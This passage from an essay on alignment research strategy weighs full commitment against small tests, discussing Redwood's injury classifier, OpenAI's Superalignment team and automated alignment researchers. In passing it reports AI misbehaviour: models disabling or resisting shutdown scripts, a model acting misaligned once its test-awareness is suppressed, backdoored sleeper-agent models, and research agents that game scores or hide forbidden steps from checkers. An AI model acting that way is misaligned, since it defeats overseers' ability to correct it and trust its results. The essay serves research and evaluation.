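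The main reason for all this is that researchers easily fool themselves. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving a technical score for one method without knowing what the score meant. The team also thinks long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps, which researchers get through faster with regular feedback. It would want tight feedback even if very capable AI were 20 years away. It thinks researchers more often stay too long with an unproductive idea than give up too early.

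One of the team's investigations shows how little work a sharp test can take. Researchers had found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was merely confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. So they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini always complied. A model determined to stay running would presumably have resisted anyway. But the result applies to one model in one setting, and the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

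That investigation answered a question about a model's behaviour, which is much narrower than an agenda. The two-week rule doesn't settle whether an agenda's core claim is true either. If a sound idea has only a 10% chance of showing any promise within two weeks, two weeks without promise are weak evidence against it, as with any other failed attempt with a power of 0.1. The team may still be right to drop the idea, because it has many others to try, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the idea is sound. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and they think some people should keep trying.

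### When the proxy is the problem

Google DeepMind warns that its method can go wrong through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. A lie detector that works only when the model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that matters. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could fail to measure progress towards the real goal, and to change it when it does fail. For some problems, the team considers today's proxies so poor that researchers should wait for better models.

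People who like proxy tasks still disagree about which ones to use. A commenter on the team's post described a trick in which researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. The trick works on current models, but the commenter expected smarter models to notice it, and suggested testing methods on models deliberately trained to be suspicious. Someone on the team's side replied that they preferred real behaviour in real models wherever it is available, because a model built for an experiment may have quirks that other models lack. Either kind of proxy can mislead, since a method that works on an unsuspecting model may fail on a suspicious one, and a failure on an artificial model may be due to how it was built.

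*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both the DeepMind team and Leo Gao, recommends choosing tasks that nobody could do well without learning something important about a network's internal structure. One example is predicting how a model's behaviour will change when researchers alter its internal activity. That would ease Yogesh's worry that a safety metric rewards methods that explain nothing. But the paper proposes training an AI assistant to do the task, and the assistant might learn how a network works without any person learning it. As a safeguard, the assistant must pass its findings through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. A high score would still show only that the assistant had understood something, unless the researchers also measured how much people had understood.

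### What defenders of commitment reply

The most direct reply is that many agendas have no essential sub-claim to test. For example, if reviewers miss most of the errors in AI-written papers, a supporter of automated alignment research can propose giving the reviewers AI help. This may be an excuse, or the supporter may be right that unaided checking was never essential. The experimenter would then have to test reviewers with AI help, and then with better AI help, and each test would be larger than the last.

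Something similar happened in interpretability. In 2023, the researcher Nick Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project that tried to find out what each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, responds to. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. That looked like strong evidence against the idea that individual neurons have meanings people can understand. Ambitious interpretability continued because it didn't depend on that idea. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts, researchers began looking for concepts in combinations of neurons instead.

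The result may also have been wrong. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, published an essay blaming it on bad tools and a lack of imagination. Using modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, he estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. He also thinks that a well-known neuron in an image model, which fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, detects V shapes. Researchers had taken that neuron as a sign that networks pack unrelated things together.

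Other researchers dispute how much this changes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but too quick to count a neuron as having a single meaning. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and his audit of language models preliminary. He also gives a figure of about 90% for a newer model, but Zvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that it isn't comparable with the original 1.7%. Even so, if Cammarata is even partly right, a small test with poor instruments misled much of a field for several years. More staff using the same tools in 2023 would probably have got the same answer, so the episode shows that a small test depends on good instruments, but not that the field needed full commitment.

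Defenders can also point out that some effects appear only at scale, but in one such case the model had to be large and the research effort didn't. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts. Before 2025, nobody had seen more than minor signs that models behave differently when they notice a test, so no small study could have tried this fix on a real case. Where an effect appears only in large models, a few people with access to one may be able to run a test that a big team without access can't.

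Researchers may not need to understand a tiny network before they can understand a huge one. Gao thinks that fully understanding GPT-1, OpenAI's small early language model, would teach researchers a lot about how to understand its successor. But Cammarata argues that larger networks have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each explanation makes the neighbouring ones easier to find. If so, failure on a tiny network might be only weak evidence about a large one.

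Another reply is that nobody could have designed a small test for the most important discoveries. A critic of the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a talk by a researcher who runs an interpretability laboratory, gives the example of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky in 1609 but discovered the moons of Jupiter. After a reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great scientific questions of his time, Bau agreed and revised the talk to mention Galileo's interest in whether the earth goes round the sun.

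With that correction, Galileo is a better example of how a small test can be enough. He was one professor who ground his own lenses, and he got important evidence on a large question without a large project. His example does still support Bau's point that researchers who must always name a practical benefit will miss things. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and gives an example from Anthropic. Researchers there wanted to know what the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, consists of. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to it. The project might have failed if they had followed Google DeepMind's rule and insisted on a proxy task from the beginning.

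### When a small test can replace commitment

Most of these replies amount to changing one of the assumptions behind the 0.07 figure. The table shows what happens to an observer who starts at 0.30 when only one assumption changes.

| Situation | Belief after a negative result | Belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| The test is right 95% of the time | 0.04 | 0.50 |
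| The test is right only 60% of the time | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The sub-claim is false in only 10% of the cases where the agenda is doomed | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| The sub-claim is false in 30% of the cases where the agenda works | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A small test loses the most value when its instruments are poor. A test that is right 60% of the time barely changes the observer's credence, and repeating it won't help if the same flaw causes every mistake. A sub-claim that nearly every agenda would satisfy is also a poor choice, because a doomed agenda will usually pass and about half or more of the few negative results will be false alarms. In the last row, the agenda can sometimes succeed even if the sub-claim is false, as when reviewers turn out to need AI help. A negative result then lowers the observer's credence only to 0.20, about as far as a failed full attempt with power between 0.4 and 0.5 would.

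So a failed small test can replace a failed full commitment when supporters and critics agree that the agenda can't do without the sub-claim, a doomed agenda would probably fail on it, and the instruments are good enough to detect that failure. If the parts of an agenda work only in combination and nobody can build stand-ins for them, a small test will miss what matters, and a negative result will carry much weight only if it comes from a serious attempt. No positive result in the right-hand column raises her credence above 0.50, so a laboratory that wants to show that an agenda works will have to attempt the agenda itself.

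## The case that commitment distorts the verdict

To attempt an alignment agenda properly, a laboratory needs people who know it well and will work on it for years. When the work ends, the same people usually write the report. They know best what they tried, but they also have the most to lose if the agenda turns out to be a dead end. Critics of full commitment can accept that the failure of a strong attempt is good evidence against a core claim, but they doubt that anyone outside the team will hear a plain account of the failure.

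### How a team can misread its own result

Motivated reinterpretation means explaining a negative result away because one wants the agenda to survive. It needn't involve lying. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people who want to believe something do so only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. But their wish affects which facts and rules they think of, so they find more support than an impartial search would. They don't notice this, and feel objective.

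In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research on whether it deters crime. At first, a single study swayed both groups. Once the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms, they found more fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted them. An alignment team always has similar criticisms available, because it can blame a failure on bad code, too few chips, too little time or technology that doesn't exist yet, and any of these may be the real reason. Expertise probably makes this worse, because an expert can think of more reasons why an experiment might have gone wrong.

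Whoever chose the agenda also has a past decision to defend. Admitting that the agenda failed would mean admitting that she spent years of her colleagues' time on the wrong idea, so she may prefer to ask for more staff. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a course of action after bad results because one chose it. Kunda describes two experiments that bear on self-justification, though only by analogy. People who had worked hard to prepare for a test, or expected to, thought they were more likely to have to take it than people who had prepared very little. In one experiment, the groups rated their own chances differently on a six-point scale but gave the same percentages for people in their position generally. Kunda suggests that people's wishes may change what they take a figure such as 60% to mean without changing the figure itself. A research leader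 could similarly keep calling an agenda "promising" while changing what she means by the word.

A team can be too optimistic even if every member reasons perfectly. Researchers disagree about any new agenda, and those who join are mostly the ones who rate it highest, including some who overrate it. Suppose a team starts with a credence of 0.90 in the core claim, an outside observer starts at 0.30, and an attempt with a power of 0.8 then fails. The observer's credence falls to 0.08, but the team's falls only to 0.64. The team can honestly say that the core claim is still probably true and apply for another grant. If the members who lose faith then leave, the team's average credence will rise even though no one has become more confident.

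Salaries and grants add a personal stake. In another experiment that Kunda describes, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article didn't present the danger as serious. This suggests that the heavy consumers' doubts came from what they stood to lose, since men presumably had similar prior beliefs about caffeine. Nobody in the experiment was defending a job, but the result might carry over to researchers who are. Full commitment raises the stake, because a researcher with three projects can drop one and keep her position, while a laboratory with a single agenda may have to close.

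After five years of working exclusively on one agenda, a team may have nobody left who knows the alternatives first-hand. Its members may not realise that a simple method from elsewhere would have scored just as well on the same task, or that a rival group explained the same finding two years earlier. Outsiders may notice, but they seldom know the team's code and data well enough to argue the point.

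### Why alignment is exposed

Kunda thinks people need a plausible case before they believe what they want to believe. An engineer who badly wants her bridge to stand can't make that case after it collapses, but alignment projects rarely fail so visibly. Researchers disagree about how to measure success, so a team can choose among several measures and argue that its favourite is the one that matters. The goal is also distant, so if a method disappoints on today's models, its supporters can still say it was meant for future ones.

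Companies do some of this work and may not publish it, for commercial reasons or because they think it could help someone do harm. Outsiders then have only the team's summary and can't check whether the team tried five measures and reported only the best one.

Commitment distorts the verdict most in agendas whose success nobody can yet measure, including several of the most ambitious. The ten measurable faults that Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers leave much less room for reinterpretation.

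### What a promising report is worth

To include all this, the model of an attempt with power s needs only one more number, b, the probability that a team whose attempt did not succeed still reports promise. Assume that a team that succeeds always reports promise and, as before, that an agenda with a false core claim never succeeds.

If the core claim is true, a promising report can come from a real success, which has probability s, or from a failure that the team presents as promising, which has probability (1 − s)b. If the core claim is false, there is no real success to report, and a promising report has probability b. So:

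likelihood ratio of a promising report = (s + (1 − s)b) / b

The table applies this to an observer who starts at 0.30 and knows what b is.

| Power (s) | Bias (b) | Ratio of a promising report | Belief after a promising report | Chance of an admitted failure | Belief after an admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.87 | 72% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 61% | 0.08 |
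| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 38% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 15% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.55 | 92% | 0.28 |

A promising report from a strong attempt is excellent evidence if the team is candid, with a ratio of about 16 when b is 0.05. If b is 0.5, the ratio drops to 1.8, which is less than the 2.9 from a small attempt by a candid team, even though the small attempt has a power of only 0.1. The strong attempt's promising report is stronger evidence than the small one's only if the strong team's b is below about 0.30.

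Bias weakens favourable reports as evidence, but not admitted failures. A team admits failure with probability (1 − s)(1 − b) if the core claim is true and 1 − b if it is false. The factor 1 − b cancels, so the ratio of the two is 1 − s whatever b is. Bias therefore makes admissions rarer, but an admission from a biased team is as strong evidence as one from a candid team.

In this model, the weak thesis, that full commitment usually makes a failure more informative, still holds with a good deal of bias. When b is 0.5, the strong attempt moves the observer's credence by about 17 percentage points, averaged over both kinds of report. The small, candid attempt moves it by about 4, because it nearly always ends in a failure that proves little. The strong attempt's average shift would fall that low only if b reached about 0.88.

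But the observer has to know how biased the team is, and usually she won't. If she assumes that b is 0.05 when it is really 0.5, a promising report will raise her credence to 0.87 instead of the correct 0.44. At that level of bias, half of all agendas with a false core claim would get a promising report.

The model also assumes that b is the same whether the core claim is true or false, which may be wrong in either direction. A team whose core claim is true may come close enough to success to have some encouraging results to report. Suppose b is 0.7 for such teams and 0.5 for the others. An admission of failure then lowers the observer's credence to 0.05, because a team with a true core claim is less likely to admit failure. But such a team may instead be able to name the part that broke, and so feel comfortable admitting failure. If b is 0.3 for these teams and still 0.5 for the others,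 an admission lowers her credence only to 0.11.

### Telling a revision from an excuse

A team that changes its account after a failure may be right to do so. Outsiders can't read its motives, but Lakatos (1973) offered a way to judge the revision itself. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, he argued that a theory's scientific value has nothing to do with how strongly anyone believes it, and called blind commitment to a theory "an intellectual crime". Since every research programme has anomalies, he judged a programme by how it handles them.

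Lakatos called a programme progressive while it kept making new predictions and some of them came true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a prediction counts as new only if neither the programme's earlier versions nor its rivals made it. A programme is degenerating if its revisions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions fail. When a planet strayed from its expected path, a follower of Newton could propose that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculate where astronomers should look. Marxists, in Lakatos's view, only explained their failed predictions after the fact. They had predicted that workers would become poorer, and when living standards rose they produced a theory of imperialism to explain why.

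Suppose an alignment team claims that AI models represent their own lies in a consistent way, and builds a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector works on a small model and fails on a larger one. The team proposes that larger models form the signal at a later stage of processing. If so, a detector that reads the later stage should work on the model where the first detector failed, and on two other large models that nobody has tried. The revision is progressive if the team publishes this prediction, then runs the tests and catches most of the lies in all three models.

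Now suppose the team says instead that the larger model's false statements weren't lies in the relevant sense, so the detector was right not to flag them. The team's only way to tell which statements count as lies is to check whether the detector flags them. When the detector fails on a third model, the team narrows the definition again. This kind of revision is degenerating, because it explains away the failure without yielding any new prediction.

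An explanation that the team makes up to fit a failure will fit it whether the core claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's credence in the claim. But if a new prediction had a 90% chance of coming true under the core claim and only a 10% chance otherwise, its success would have a likelihood ratio of 9, enough to bring an observer whose credence had fallen to 0.08 back up to 0.44.

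Lakatos later accepted that a prediction can count as new even if people already knew the fact, provided nobody had designed the theory to explain it. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and he hadn't designed it to do so. An alignment team can therefore get some credit for explaining an old result, but it has to show that it didn't design its revision to fit that result. It also has to know what rival theories predict, which is hard if everyone who understood those theories has left.

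Busy work can hide degeneration. Lakatos thought a programme was in trouble if it ended up solving only problems it had created for itself. He accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of starting with the question of how facts support scientific theories and finishing with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A team that spends three years repairing faults in its own measuring tool can publish steadily without getting any closer to making an AI system safe.

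Lakatos's test gives less guidance on when to stop. He thought young programmes deserved leniency because they may take decades to produce results. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend pointed out that if funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, and if they don't, it's unclear what difference the label "degenerating" makes. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone what to do with them.

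Urbach, one of Lakatos's own collaborators, gave critics a good example in 1974 when he argued, with Lakatos's encouragement, that environmental explanations of IQ differences between groups were degenerating. Thirteen years later, research found large differences in scores between generations that heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead. So a degenerating record makes an agenda less likely to succeed but doesn't rule out success.

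Lakatos thought scientists could honestly stick with a degenerating programme as long as they kept the record public. A team that publishes its failures as failures and carries on anyway may be stubborn, but it isn't misleading anyone.

### When stubbornness helps a field

Even a team that judges its own agenda badly might help the rest of its field. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in them, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and few took it seriously again until the late 1970s. The idea was correct, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing it. If more researchers had stubbornly ignored Palmer, they might have discovered this sooner.

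The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce a computer model in 2010. In the model, a group of scientists chooses between two slot machines, which stand for two theories or methods and pay out 50% and 49.9% of the time. Each scientist starts with random opinions of the machines. In every round, she plays the machine she thinks is better 1,000 times, then uses Bayes' theorem to update her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. If a run of bad luck convinces everyone that the better machine is worse, they all stop playing it and never discover the mistake.

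Zollman found that groups chose correctly more often when their members saw fewer of one another's results, because chance misleading results in one place didn't mislead everyone at once. Very strong initial opinions had a similar benefit in groups where everyone saw all the results. But when scientists held very strong opinions and also saw few results, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

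Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, gave the scientists a bias instead. Their model has the same two machines, and everyone shares all their results. Each scientist always accepts her own results, but the less probable a colleague's results are given her current beliefs, the more likely she is to ignore them. If she puts the probability at 10%, she accepts the results 56% of the time with a mild bias and 32% of the time with a stronger one.

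The more biased the scientists were, the more often their group settled on the better machine. Those who preferred it kept using it after a few bad results from their colleagues, which produced the evidence that eventually convinced the rest. But the biased groups took much longer to agree. Every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased groups still hadn't after 30,000. Gabriel and O'Connor note that a group that needs a decent option soon may do better with less stubbornness, even if it then misses the best option more often.

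The benefit also depends on the scientists always staying at least slightly open to unwelcome evidence. In earlier work by Gabriel and O'Connor, the scientists rejected any results that seemed too improbable. Some groups split permanently into two camps, and strongly biased groups did worse than unbiased ones. Zollman, in a talk on another model, reports that biased scientists can outperform unbiased ones, but that small changes in how a biased community is organised can turn its performance from excellent to abysmal. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) adds that mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

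These models are better evidence for the value of stubbornness in a field than for tolerating bias in a team's reports. The scientists in Zollman's 2010 model and in Gabriel and O'Connor's may be slow to accept what others find, but they report their own results accurately, so their b, as used above, is zero. If they also reported their losing rounds as promising, their colleagues would learn from false data, and neither model shows that the group would benefit.

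Alignment research also differs from playing slot machines because a player sees thousands of clear wins and losses, while an alignment team may get a handful of ambiguous results in several years. And the models show a benefit from stubbornness only when some scientists are still playing each machine. A laboratory that stubbornly pursues one agenda may help the field if others are pursuing different ones. If most of the field's money and staff have gone to the same agenda, the laboratory is protecting the option that was least in danger of being dropped too soon.

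## What under-resourced attempts have left unsettled

If the argument for full commitment is right, limited attempts at alignment agendas should mostly end without an answer. Three well-documented attempts did: Redwood Research's text filter, OpenAI's Superalignment team, and a series of experiments in which people or AI systems debate in front of a judge. But they fell short for different reasons, only some of which a bigger budget would have fixed.

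### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that started in 2021, used a harmless stand-in for an AI catastrophe in one of its first projects. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to describe anyone being injured. Redwood wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never broke this rule. The team believed nobody had yet got a neural network to avoid such a hard-to-define failure so reliably.

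Its method was adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and researchers then train the model on those inputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe how it worked. They trained a classifier on 166,210 snippets of fan fiction to estimate how likely a sentence was to involve an injury, and blocked any sentence that scored above a very low threshold. Then they attacked it in three rounds:

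- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand that were meant to slip past the classifier.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, which added another 12,514.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

The training worked by one measure, the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier. From the original classifier to the final one, that time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

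On ordinary story text, the training made no visible difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a random test set. These counts are too small to reveal a modest improvement. If two misses reflected the original classifier's true failure rate and training had halved that rate, there would still have been a 26% chance of seeing two or more misses. A tenfold improvement would have been easier to notice, because it would have reduced that chance to about 2%.

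After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool to look for a more blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. In it, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly in the middle of a gentle garden scene. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

In September 2022 the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, published a frank retrospective under his username: dmz (2022), *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. The team had fallen well short of its target, he wrote, but didn't think it had demonstrated a negative result either, because poor choices in the training could explain the outcome. He listed several:

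- The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. They naturally wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died the day before, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones.
- The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools. Many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it, and the classifier may have learned to spot the telltale signs of an attack without becoming more reliable elsewhere.
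- The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and couldn't learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of the tool-assisted snippets harmless.
- The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. A bigger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but that would have taught the team little about alignment.

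Ziegler also regretted the tone of Redwood's original blog post, which he said had given a misleading impression of how much the project had accomplished, and the team added a notice to it. Redwood voluntarily corrected a promising report on an attempt that had missed its goal, which is good evidence of candour, but readers who saw only the original version would have come away too optimistic.

When a reader asked why Redwood was stopping if it knew what had gone wrong, dmz replied that the team could learn faster in simpler settings. Fixing the problems would have meant changing the task and training the story-writing model itself, which amounted to starting over. This left the original question open, and the team concluded only that people shouldn't expect to achieve this kind of reliability easily, "while making lots of mistakes".

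Critics outside Redwood thought the outcome had been predictable. In 2023 some of them pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial inputs, with little success. Even when attackers could make only barely perceptible changes to an image, the best-defended models classified fewer than half of the images correctly on a standard benchmark. Redwood had let its attackers write anything they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading the literature more thoroughly.

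If they are right, the attempt had low power from the start, so its failure is even less informative than it looks. A sceptic of adversarial training would have to rely on the decade of earlier failures, because Redwood's adds very little to the case against it.

One of Redwood's advisers disagreed with the critics about the choice of problem. He said that any ambitious project that fails can be made to look doomed in hindsight, and blamed Redwood's execution. In his view, the team had taken on two hard goals at once: defending against unrestricted attacks, and doing so for a rule that only people could judge. He also wrote about the follow-up to the injury classifier, a line of work in simpler settings that Redwood dropped after several months of disappointing progress. He thought it would have been better to decide to stop after one or two months. Some of the delay came from unfamiliarity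 with the literature, as the team spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem.

Later research on adversarial training has given mixed results. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. Adversarial training didn't remove the behaviour, and could teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had more success in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) with filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a single trick that worked on all the forbidden questions, but someone found one in a later public trial of an improved version. Filters have become much harder to beat, but neither study demonstrates the near-perfect reliability that Redwood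 wanted.

Redwood's project settled so little mainly because it was poorly designed. Hiring twice as many contractors would only have produced more borderline examples. The critics counted about $21 million in grants to Redwood, roughly a third of it for running a shared office, so the organisation was not short of money by the field's standards. A larger model would have helped with some of the failures, but the team itself said these were the wrong failures to study. A second attempt with a better design might have settled more, so Redwood lacked persistence more than money. That doesn't mean it should have persisted, because the same people may have learned more per month from something else.

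### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI came much closer to promising the kind of commitment the argument calls for. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), the company announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It set a four-year deadline and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort" could solve the problem, but didn't guarantee success.

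The team planned to automate alignment research by building an AI system about as good at it as a person, then running that system on vast computing power to align more capable ones. To trust this system, the team needed a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, ways to search for problems in its behaviour and internal workings, and a test of the whole process. For the test, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their methods detected them. OpenAI defined success as evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

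Less than a year later the company disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said the team never got close to 20%, and that company leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and had found it harder and harder to do its research.

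Nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% each year, a fourfold difference. It could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. That last schedule was an example of how loosely people could read the promise, not an estimate of what the team received. The argument for commitment needs a pledge that people can check, and this one was so vague that no one could say after a year whether the company had kept to it. All of Kahn's sources did agree that the team's share was far too low.

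The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working with the team, and nobody left on it had enough influence in the company to argue for its share of the chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. By May 2024 both leaders had left, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other groups.

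The team's best-known result was a paper published in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a much stronger model. They couldn't test people supervising a superhuman AI, so they had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model to do a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. To see what the large model could do with perfect supervision, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

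performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 70% and the copy trained on correct answers scores 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the training was changed to encourage it to trust its own confident answers. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task close to the one companies use to train their models' behavior.

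Kahn describes these experiments as successfully getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept, and none worked consistently in every setting. They also give two reasons why supervising a superhuman AI may be harder. Such an AI would probably be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may not have been good at imitating a small model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, so its ability to do them may have been unusually easy to bring out.

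The paper was a good small test of one part of the plan, with a moderately positive result, but the plan as a whole was never tested. The team lasted ten of its planned 48 months, without most of the promised chips, and nobody could reasonably have expected it to build an automated alignment researcher in that time. OpenAI's decision to disband the team was therefore no reason for someone who gave the core claim a 30% chance in July 2023 to lower that figure.

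Of the three cases, this one best fits the argument for full commitment, because too little effort was plainly a cause. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. But the models were also too weak. GPT-4, the strongest model the team used in its paper, was nowhere near able to run a research project by itself. Even if the company had provided the full 20% from the first day, the team would probably have needed to wait for better models to try the central part of the plan.

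### Automated researchers in 2026

By 2026 much better models existed. Early that year Anthropic built AI agents that could propose ideas, run experiments and improve on the results. It gave them the problem from the Superalignment paper, which was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented this work as a way to find out whether AI models could help align their successors.

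In August, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper at OpenAI, published the study of ten known faults in small models. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, chose one to try, wrote a program that trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their findings and could build on one another's code.

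Chen and colleagues worked hard to prevent false successes. An agent's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so it got zero if any of them failed to improve. A method was disqualified if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. To prevent after-the-fact explanations, the agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before each run and couldn't change the paper once it had seen the result, a stricter rule than most human teams accept.

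For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

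The comparison gives the agents an advantage. People submitted an idea once and never saw how it did, while the agents tried about 150 methods and reported the best. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

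They also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that on problems like these the agents didn't need a person to choose their direction. In another early experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 helped train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the unfinished model came close to the released version's scores, but only on the ten faults in the study, which are a small part of what alignment involves.

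Monitors flagged 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, for cheating, and the researchers threw those out. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, some had built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some had hidden a forbidden step from the program that checked their code. Nobody knows how many other agents cheated without being caught.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner state their findings a little more strongly in their Anthropic blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, than in their paper. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" faults. In the paper, they also write that the methods "largely" preserve a model's other abilities, but they often leave out "largely" in the post.

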